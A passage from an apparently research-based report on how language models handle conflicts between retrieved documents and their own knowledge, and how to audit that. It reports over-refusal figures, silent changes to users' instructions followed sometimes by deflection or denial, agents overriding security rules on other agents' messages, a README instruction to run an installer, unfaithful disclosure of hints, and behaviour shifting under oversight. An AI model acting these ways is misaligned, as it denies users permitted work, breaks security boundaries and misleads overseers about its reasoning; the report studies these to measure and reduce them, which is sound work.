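A model should also decline when neither source is good enough. Kim and colleagues built a training set from 500 questions a model knew and 500 it didn't. They paired each question with its original passage, an altered passage, a random passage and a retrieved passage without the answer, making 4,000 examples. The target was the passage's answer if the passage contained one, the remembered answer if the passage didn't but the model knew it, and "unanswerable" otherwise.

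After learning to decline, Llama-3 8B answered 67.9% of trivia questions correctly, declined 16.8% and got 15.3% wrong. A version trained always to answer got 75.5% right and 24.5% wrong. Learning to decline therefore reduced right answers by 7.6 points and wrong ones by 9.2 points, which is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one. On unfamiliar subjects, however, the model declined more questions whose answers it knew. Because the training treated the altered passages as true, it also encouraged the model to believe any passage that contained an answer.

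Zhou, Huang and colleagues found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that irrelevant documents alone can cause over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. Qwen-2.5-7B never declined such questions without documents but declined 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant documents. The table compares that model with three trained versions. A decision counts as good if the model answers correctly or declines a question it doesn't know.

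| Training | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant documents | Good decisions, ten irrelevant | Good decisions, one relevant in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| Decline unknown questions, no documents in training | 67.8% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Decline unknown questions, irrelevant documents in training | 27.0% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| Always answer, relevant and irrelevant documents in training | 0% | 43.0% | 82.0% |

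R-tuning, which trains a model to refuse without giving it documents, nearly doubled over-refusal. Training with irrelevant documents in view reduced over-refusal but made the model worse at using relevant ones. Eliminating all refusals also removed the useful ones.

Zhou and colleagues then added a check at answering time, which used the difference in the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to decide whether it should answer from memory, answer from the documents or decline. With ten irrelevant documents, the model trained on irrelevant documents now made good decisions 72.9% of the time, and over-refusal fell to 17.6%. The method requires thresholds tuned on similar questions.

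*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in long answers, models could avoid false statements simply by including less information. A reward for reliability therefore has to count useful content as well as errors.

### Adjusting word probabilities

Like activation steering, some methods leave the weights alone. They change the probabilities as the model writes. The usual approach compares the probability of each possible next word with and without the document. Context-aware decoding, a method by Shi and colleagues, gives each word this score:

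score = (1 + w) × log P(word with document) − w × log P(word without document)

Suppose the question is Kevin De Bruyne's native language, the right answer is "Dutch", and a false document says "English". If those are the only two possible words, the probabilities might be:

| Next word | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| English | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With w set to 1, the odds of "English" become 1.5² / 0.25 = 9 to 1, so its probability rises from 60% to 90%. The method amplifies the document's effect on the probabilities whether the document's claim is true or false.

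Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, designed CK-PLUG to push in either direction and to act only where it detects a conflict. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible words. Confidence Gain is the fall in entropy when the document is added:

Confidence Gain = H(without document) − H(with document)

Here it is 0.72 − 0.97 = −0.25. A negative value means that the document made the model less sure, which CK-PLUG treats as a sign of conflict. It then computes a new score for each leading word:

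score = α × log P(without) + (1 − α) × log [P(with) / P(without)]

The first term favours memory, and the second favours whatever the document made more likely. The software turns the scores back into probabilities, which gives "English" 86% at α = 0 and 20% at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the terms for memory cancel out, so the words rank in the same order as with the document alone, but their probabilities are more even, with "English" at 55%.

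In tests with altered passages, raising CK-PLUG's α from 0 to 1 increased Llama-3-8B's memorization ratio from 9.9% to 71.9%. Without CK-PLUG, the ratio was 43.5%. At α = 0, the output contained either the remembered answer or the passage's answer 82.4% of the time when CK-PLUG made changes only at apparent conflicts, but only 53.8% of the time without that restriction.

CK-PLUG can also set α automatically:

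α = H(with) / (H(without) + H(with))

In the example, α is 0.57 and "English" falls to 49%, just below "Dutch". With ordinary retrieved documents, automatic control slightly improved most of Llama-3-8B's scores. For example, its score on Natural Questions rose from 45.2% to 46.5%.

The formulas imply two limitations. If CK-PLUG acts only when the document raises entropy, the automatic α is always above 0.5, so CK-PLUG can move the model only towards memory and can't help when the model ignores a good document. It also doesn't act when a false document makes the model confident in a false answer. For example, if "English" had a probability of 0.95 with the document, Confidence Gain would be +0.44, and CK-PLUG would do nothing.

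This may explain why CK-PLUG did poorly in the Knowledgeable-R1 tests. With wrong documents, it averaged 9.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below the 10.9% for plain prompting. It also did worse than plain prompting on Llama-3.1-8B.

*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) offers a similar way to adjust how much a model relies on context, using separate proxy models, for collections that vary in quality. Any such method also needs to be adjusted for each task, since stronger reliance on context hurt performance on the memory tasks that Sun and colleagues tested.

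### Training on source priority

Other training teaches models which instructions to obey. Mistakes about this have had serious consequences. Some OpenAI agents that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override their security rules.

In October, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA don't include conflicts between two instructions that set competing tasks. The sets do include conflicts over how to do a task and conflicts between a task and a restriction on it.

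Chen and colleagues created 9,544 such examples. In one, the system message says to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response wraps the user's message in tags without obeying it. Short programs generated the right and wrong responses, and the models trained on these pairs of responses with DPO.

The measure was accuracy under conflict as a percentage of accuracy without conflict, so a model that scores 60% with a conflict and 80% without one gets 75%. Across four tests of more realistic conflicts, training raised this figure by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In one case, a code repository's README file contained an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run it, while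 the trained one summarized the repository and asked first.

Some combinations of training and test scored above 100%, meaning the model did better when a conflict was present. Chen and colleagues regard this as over-defence and recommend adding examples without conflicts. They didn't test attacks tailored to the trained models.

Ranking instructions by the message they appear in doesn't settle which facts a model should believe. Swapping two conflicting instructions between the system and user messages changes which one the model should follow, but moving a factual claim between messages doesn't change whether it is true. A model trained to rank instructions this way might apply the same ranking to facts and trust a shop's system message from March that says a lamp is in stock, even though a tool now reports none left.

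### Training agents to use retrieved runs

Filters on an agent's memory control which past runs it sees, but training can change how it uses them. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (March 2026), Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues placed two retrieved runs in each training prompt and trained the model to predict the actions of a successful run on the current task. The memory also contained failed runs, so training gave the model some incentive to use retrieved runs selectively.

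The agent was trained on easier types of task and tested on harder types it hadn't trained on. During testing, it could retrieve scripted expert runs of the harder types. The table shows its success on the harder tasks.

| Method | Ministral 3-8B, ALFWorld | Qwen 2.5-7B, ALFWorld | Ministral 3-8B, ScienceWorld | Qwen 2.5-7B, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved runs, no training | 47.5% | 70.5% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
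| Ordinary training, no retrieved runs | 34.4% | 21.3% | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary training, runs added at test time | 67.2% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 23.4% |
| Training with retrieved runs | 88.5% | 90.2% | 42.2% | 29.7% |

The advantage often persisted with only five expert runs per type of task, or with less polished runs from a stronger model. On ALFWorld, Ministral improved on a second attempt when the only record was its own first attempt, although all 61 first attempts had failed, but on ScienceWorld, reusing the first attempt hurt performance. Training with retrieved runs did not help Gemma 3-4B on the harder ScienceWorld tasks.

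These experiments don't show whether the trained agents would notice that a successful run was out of date, because the rules of the simulated worlds stayed fixed and an agent rarely needed to check whether an old command still worked. Training agents to use past runs more effectively could make them more vulnerable when the rules change.

### A training set that rewards neither trust nor doubt

A balanced training set would make every blanket policy score badly. One way is to divide questions equally among six cases, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

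| Model's own answer | Document | Best response | Always follow the document | Always use memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Own answer | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Document's answer | 1 | −1 |
| Right | Right | Shared answer | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Irrelevant | Own answer | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Irrelevant | Decline | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Decline | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **0** | **0** |

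Here, a model that always follows the document declines when the document is irrelevant. Always declining also scores 0, so a model can score higher only by telling the cases apart.

The training examples therefore need clues that indicate whether a document is right. The same process should produce both right and wrong documents. If researchers write the wrong ones with a language model but take the right ones from real websites, the model being trained may learn to tell them apart by writing style. Sources should also have consistent track records. For example, one invented newspaper could be right 90% of the time and one forum 55%. Some documents should be copies of others, to teach the model that repetition alone adds no evidence.

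For some questions, the model should state the probability that a document's answer is right and receive a penalty equal to the squared error. If the answer has an 89% chance of being right, stating 0.89 gives an average penalty of 0.098, compared with 0.11 for stating 1. If the chance is 39%, the average penalties are 0.238 for stating 0.39 and 0.61 for stating 1. This penalty encourages the model to hold moderate beliefs as well as make the right choice.

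Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect documents could make a model too suspicious of a reliable collection. The proportions should vary between groups of examples, and the prompt should describe the collection, so that the model learns to trust a checked manual more than an open web search. Some tasks should treat the document as the authority, such as when a user asks for a summary or supplies the rules of a game. The training set should also place true and false claims equally often in system messages, user messages and tool results, so that a message's rank doesn't predict whether its claims are true.

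An agent's training set should include past runs that still work, runs with one outdated step, and runs from tasks that only look similar to the current one. The reward should depend on the final state of the task, with a small penalty for each check. The agent would then lose reward both for copying an outdated step and for rechecking every step of a run that still works.

Developers would have to retest which questions the model can answer as training proceeds. The model may learn to answer a question it couldn't answer at the start, and the old label would then reward it for declining to answer.

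## How to audit deference

An audit of deference measures how often a model follows supplied material when the material is right and when it is wrong. It takes a few hundred questions, a script that sends them to the model, and someone to check the answers.

### The procedure

Suppose one question asks when the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, opened. The right answer is 1890.

1. Ask the model the question ten times without any material, each time in a new conversation. Its most common reply is its own answer, and the share of replies that agree is a rough measure of its confidence.
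2. Write two versions of a document that differ only in the disputed claim. One gives 1890, eight years after work began. The other gives 1894 and twelve years, because a leftover "eight years" would reveal the change.
3. Ask again with each version, also in new conversations. Sort the replies into the document's answer, the model's own answer, both, no answer and something else.
4. Pick out the conflicts in which exactly one side is right. If the model already believes 1890, the wrong document creates one. If it believes 1889, the right document does.
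5. Repeat the test with a different source, task wording or number of copies, changing one thing at a time.

A strong model gets few questions wrong, so the auditor needs some hard questions to see whether the model accepts correction. Questions about news work well. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly without an article and 97.1% with the right one.

The "something else" category matters too. When Wu and colleagues gave models a wrong document on questions the models had answered correctly, Llama-3 followed the document less often than GPT-4o (52.9% against 60.8%). But Llama-3 also kept its right answer less often (20.8% against 32.7%), because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases.

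The auditor can vary the source by attributing the same text to a reference work, a newspaper or an anonymous post. The auditor can also vary the task by asking either when the bridge opened or what date the page gives, whether or not that date is correct. Wu and colleagues compared a "strict" prompt, which told the model to follow the document literally, with a "loose" one, which asked for reasonable judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed documents less often, and the rate at which it followed them fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose.

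Testing how copies affect deference requires four versions: one page, three copies of that page, three independently written pages that agree, and one page with two others on unrelated subjects. The last version isolates the effect of extra text. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the original one, GPT-4o followed wrong documents much less often (38.3% instead of 58.2%) and right ones slightly less often (86.8% instead of 90.3%). Claude Opus followed wrong documents 5 percentage points less often and right ones 12 points less often.

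### A worked example

Suppose exactly one side is right in every conflict. The model follows a wrong document in 62 of 100 cases and rejects a right one in 15 of 100. It is therefore correct in 38% of conflicts with a wrong document and 85% of conflicts with a right one. If p is the share of documents that are right, then:

accuracy = 0.85p + 0.38(1 − p)

| Documents that are right | This model | Always follow | Never follow |
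|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82.7% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 52.1% | 30% | 70% |

The model is as accurate as a policy of always following the documents when 0.85p + 0.38(1 − p) = p, where p is the share of documents that are correct. This gives a p of about 72%. Letting the model judge which documents to follow is the best policy only when p is between about 42% and 72%. Above that range, the company running the model would do better to have it follow every document. Below it, the company would do better to give the model no documents.

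These figures are estimates. With 100 cases of each kind, the true tie could plausibly be from about 60% to 81%. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to about 68% to 75%.

A single average score hides all this. A second model that follows wrong documents 31% of the time and rejects right ones 46% of the time also scores 61.5% when half the documents are right. But when 95% are right, it scores about 55%, compared with 82.7% for the first model. If an auditor published only the 61.5%, a company would have no way to choose between the two models.

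In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash on original and altered passages. With an ordinary retrieval prompt, the model scored 84.9% on original passages and 63.0% on altered ones. With a prompt that made it examine the conflict, it scored 67.2% and 78.1%. The harmonic means, which give more weight to the lower score, were 72.3% and 72.2%. By these scores, the second prompt is better only when fewer than about 46% of passages are unaltered, and a collection like that would be unusually bad.

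An auditor should also state what each rate is a percentage of. Wu and colleagues give the rate at which GPT-4o followed a wrong document over its own right answer as 60.8% in one table and 30.4% in another. The lower figure is half the higher one for all six models, to within rounding, so the lower figures seem to be percentages of all conflicts, including those in which the document was right.

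### The deference curve

A deference curve plots how often a model follows the supplied material against how likely that material is to be right. It shows whether the model defers more to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, which two rates alone can't show.

To draw this plot, the auditor groups the conflicts by source and by the model's confidence in its own answer. Each group's horizontal position is the share of its conflicts in which the document is right, and its vertical position is the share in which the model follows the document. As in a balanced training set, each source should have a consistent track record, and the prompt should describe that record.

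When the model has to pick one answer and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal curve is a step. The model should never follow documents in groups where fewer than half are right, and always follow them in groups where more than half are. If 70% of the documents in a group are right, following all of them makes the model correct 70% of the time. Following a random 70% of them would make it correct only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), though it may look well calibrated. A diagonal line is ideal only when the model states a probability instead of picking an answer.

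The step moves if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If following a wrong document does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the model should follow only documents that are more than 90% likely to be right. If the task is to summarize a document, the ideal curve is instead a flat line at 100%.

If the model in the worked example ignored the source, it would follow 64% of documents in a group where 10% are right, and 83% in a group where 90% are right. The line rises a little because the model can sometimes distinguish right claims from wrong ones by their content. But it is far too flat, and much too high for groups where few documents are right.

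Wu and colleagues plotted related curves for the effects of a model's confidence and the size of an alteration. Models that scored better overall started out following wrong documents less often, and their rate of following them also fell faster as the alterations grew. Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less than GPT-4o at the same degree of alteration. Such curves show what a model responds to but not whether it responds enough, because neither confidence nor the size of an alteration measures the chance that the document is right.

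### Tracing which source controlled an answer

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a passage repeating the common misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" may have spotted the conflict, ignored the passage or simply repeated what it remembered.

The simplest way to test whether a document controls a model's answer is to change the document and ask again. If the model answers 1894 when a page gives that as the Forth Bridge's opening year, and 1897 when the page is changed to 1897, the page controls the answer. If the model answers 1890, the correct year, both times, the page doesn't control the answer, though the model may have read the page and rejected its date.

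Chen and colleagues went further and tested whether the model's written reasoning about a conflict affected its answer. Their prompt had the model write out five steps:

1. the answer the passage implies
2. the model's own answer
3. whether the two differ
4. the specific claim that causes the conflict, and whether it contradicts established facts
5. a final answer

They then inserted a false sentence into the reasoning, "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists", and forced the model to answer. They measured sensitivity as the share of accuracy lost:

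sensitivity = (original accuracy − accuracy after the insertion) / original accuracy

With the five-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on 2,250 altered passages fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a sensitivity of 64.1%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 61.1%, a sensitivity of 4.1%. The five steps seem to have influenced Gemini's answers.

Three Claude models gave a different result. The five-step prompt raised their accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points over an ordinary retrieval prompt, but the false sentence barely changed it (sensitivities ranged from about −3% to 7%). An auditor who read a Claude model's account of how it resolved a conflict would therefore have little reason to think the account had produced the answer.

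The inserted sentence is both a false claim and a command to trust the passage, so Gemini may have followed the command without being misled by the claim. Chen and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after the second step. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, below the 44.7% that Gemini scored with no passage, so the cut probably broke the format of the answer as well as removing the reasoning. A cleaner test would change only the model's stated answer in step 2.

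The method has two other limits. The model gives its own answer with the passage in the prompt, so the passage may have influenced that answer. The prompt also changes the behaviour it is meant to reveal, since it raised Gemini's accuracy on altered passages by 15 points. Much of that gain came just from alerting the model to possible conflicts, as a one-line instruction to override the passage when it contradicts established facts raised accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%.

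Another part of the experiment shows why an audit should begin by asking the questions without any material. Chen and colleagues took 500 questions that people often get wrong and, for each one, supplied the most common misconception as the document. With an ordinary retrieval prompt, Gemini scored 15.0%. But they didn't also ask the questions without a document, so nobody can tell how many of the wrong answers the document caused.

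### Swapping an agent's history

For an agent, the supplied material includes the record of its earlier steps. The auditor can stop a run partway through, save the record and the state of the task, and continue from that point with different versions of the record. Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote agents' histories and found that a mismatch between the record and the real state of the task causes problems by itself, so the audit has to vary both the record and the state.

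Suppose an agent is booking hotel rooms for 40 conference speakers and has reached the twentieth. Four versions of the same moment test different things:

| Record of the last booking | What the hotel's system shows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two nights, as requested | Two nights | Continue with the next speaker |
| Three nights, by mistake | Three nights | Correct the booking |
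| Two nights, confirmed | No booking | Notice and book the room |
| Booking failed | Two nights | Notice and avoid booking twice |

The first version tests for under-deference, which an agent shows if it books the room again or rechecks all twenty bookings even though the record is sound. The other three test for over-deference, and the auditor should score them using the hotel's system, not the agent's final report. Each version needs many runs because agents' behavior varies between runs. A further version should replace the mistake with neutral text of the same length, to distinguish errors the agent copied from errors caused by distraction.

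The auditor can also vary the number of faulty steps in the record, as Camassa and Shiller did with scripted replies, and whether the record is the agent's own or another model's. Finding how many faulty steps it takes to change the agent's behaviour is more informative than testing any single number.

Another useful test is whether an agent keeps following a pattern after it stops holding. In *Beyond the Task* (2026), agents searched a set of rooms for items, and in some episodes a hidden shortcut pointed to the right room. With the shortcut present, GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often and needed 23% fewer steps. For some requests, the shortcut pointed to the wrong room, and GPT-6.1 Sol still went there 59% of the time, compared with 34% by chance. None of the agents commented on the change in any of 60 episodes.

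### Does the model admit what it used?

An audit should score whether a model follows supplied material separately from whether it reports doing so, using the same cases for both. Claude Code, for instance, reported nearly every outdated instruction file but usually followed it anyway.

Researchers usually test disclosure with planted hints. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model changes its answer when the hint is there, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

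*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Later that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint and got lower figures, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their test added graduate-level science questions, and the type of hint also makes a large difference.

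In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. Across all models, acknowledgement was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that gave someone's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted acknowledgement better than its size did.

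Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but deliberately leave it out of what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, the lower figure is the relevant one for a user who sees only the answer.

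These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On the opinion hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, hardly better than chance. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore reflect only a difference in scoring.

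Whether a hint is helpful or harmful can also affect whether the model acknowledges it. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An audit that planted only harmful hints would have made the model look very open about its sources.

A model that discloses more doesn't necessarily judge better. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, about the colours of shapes. They marked each image to suggest a wrong answer, then added a sentence suggesting the same answer. The table shows the results for 50 images that the model had got right without the marks or the sentence.

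| The model's response | Misleading marks only | Marks and misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, cue mentioned | 4 | 43 |
| Wrong answer, no cue mentioned | 40 | 6 |
| Cue resisted and mentioned | 3 | 0 |
| Cue resisted, not mentioned | 3 | 1 |

Silent errors fell from 40 to 6, but total errors rose from 44 to 49. In 35 of those 49 cases, the model mentioned the sentence but not the marks. A single disclosure score would have counted these as full admissions. In another test, on 49 images, warning the model that a suggestion might be wrong also cut silent errors, from 39 to 5, while total errors stayed at 43.

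Models also report influences that were never there. In *Beyond the Task*, agents claimed to notice a pattern in 27% to 67% of the episodes that contained none. They rarely mentioned real patterns, although the rate varied by model: GPT-6.1 Sol stated the shortcut in 7% of episodes and Gemini 4 Argon in 67%. An auditor therefore needs control runs without planted material. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) used 1,520 such runs to measure how often its detector wrongly flagged each of eight models.

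A model that scores well on disclosure may score worse after retraining. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) measured how often models admitted failing a task across several runs of the same reinforcement learning. The average rate stayed between 63% and 71% throughout training, but the standard deviation between runs grew from 6.1 points at step 15 to 18.5 points at step 300. A model's task performance had no detectable relation to how often it admitted failure. An auditor should therefore retest each new version of a model, even if its developer hasn't changed the training method.

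### Silent changes to a user's instructions

A model can also depart from a user's request without saying so. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests each (2,175 runs). The requests included drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, writing a staff policy and updating a company's software interface. A model passed if it wrote what the user requested or kept its suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. It failed if it weakened or altered the instruction without mentioning the change.

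Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 42.8% of requests and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The next highest were Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%, and the 13 non-Claude models averaged 5.8%. On legal work, the two Claude models failed 70.8% of the time and the others 19.9%. AlShikh then challenged 65 of the changes made by the Claude models over four turns of conversation. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

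The main percentages count runs without a usable result as passes. AlShikh also gives rates for completed runs only, which are 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2. These rates imply that about 11 of Opus's 145 runs and 25 of Fable's had no usable result.

AlShikh, whom Writer lists as its co-founder and chief technology officer, has a commercial interest in the outcome. Writer sells AI models and agents to businesses. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) reports that the company promoted its new model in August with its own evaluation, in which Palmyra X6 scored 0.87, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.80. That interest doesn't make the result wrong, and the gap between the Claude models and the rest is too large to be chance. But judging whether a redrafted clause weakens an instruction leaves more room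 for bias than checking a date. A repeat by researchers without a competing product would be more useful than further analysis of the same runs.

The experiment concerns instructions, whereas most of a deference audit concerns facts. If two companies have agreed on payment within 90 days, the user's request to write "90 days" is an instruction, not a claim that could be false. A model that writes "60 days" has disobeyed, even if 60 days is better practice. Because a model could handle every factual conflict well and still disobey instructions like this, an auditor who wants to cover both should score them separately. To score instructions, the auditor should compare each clause of the draft with the request and check whether the model pointed out any differences.

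### How an audit can mislead

**Implausible false claims** make a model look more discerning than it is. For example, some of Jeripity Venkata's randomly chosen wrong answers were so absurd that a model could reject them without knowing the right answer. A better test uses mistakes that people make, such as giving last year's figure or the date of a similar event.

Language models often write the altered passages. Chen and colleagues note that such text tends to be more uniform than human misinformation, so a model may learn to recognise it. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote their altered passages and was fooled by them more than the Claude models were, scoring 63.0% with an ordinary retrieval prompt against 76.0% to 79.4% for the Claude models. Gemini may be the weaker judge, or it may be more easily misled by its own writing. Chen and colleagues also checked a sample by hand and found that 92% of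 the alterations created a real conflict. If the other 8% still supported the right answer, a model that followed every passage would seem to have resisted 8% of the false ones.

**Models that recognise a test** may behave differently in ordinary use. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) offers indirect evidence by comparing models that were told about oversight with models that were not. In one setting, telling models about oversight lowered their average rate of distorting information from 32.4% to 25.4%, though most of the individual decreases were within the range of random variation. A model that identifies a likely audit of deference could rely less on every document. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test contains far more errors than real collections do, which could itself reveal that it is a test. An auditor can hide a few altered documents among many real ones,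 use requests from the company's own logs and check whether the model's reasoning mentions being tested.

**Crude answer matching** fails on the replies a good model tends to give. If the model writes "This page says 1894, but the bridge opened in 1890", a search for "1894" counts the reply as following the document and a search for "1890" counts it as correct. Chen and colleagues warn that their text matching may have given credit for hedged answers. A language model can sort replies better than a keyword search, but people should check a sample. Rahimiakbar and colleagues had two people label 100 responses, who agreed 86% of the time on whether a response mentioned the marks in the image and 91% of the time on whether it mentioned the misleading sentence. After the two settled their differences, the language model's labels matched theirs in 112 of 113 judgements.

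**Wrong reference answers** do the most damage when the model is strong. Young cites an estimate that 6.7% of the answers in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, are wrong. Young argues that this doesn't affect the disclosure results, because a model either mentions a hint or doesn't, whatever the right answer is. But it does affect an audit of deference, because the auditor has to know whether the model or the supplied material is right.

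Suppose a model knows the true answer to 95% of 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 67 of them. The model will correctly disagree with the key on about 64 of those 67, and it will get about 47 of the other questions wrong. The auditor will treat both groups as questions on which the model needs correcting, although the key is wrong on more than half of them. When the model sensibly rejects a document that repeats the key's error, the audit will record under-deference. Before running the test, someone should look up the answer to every question on which the model consistently disagrees with the key.
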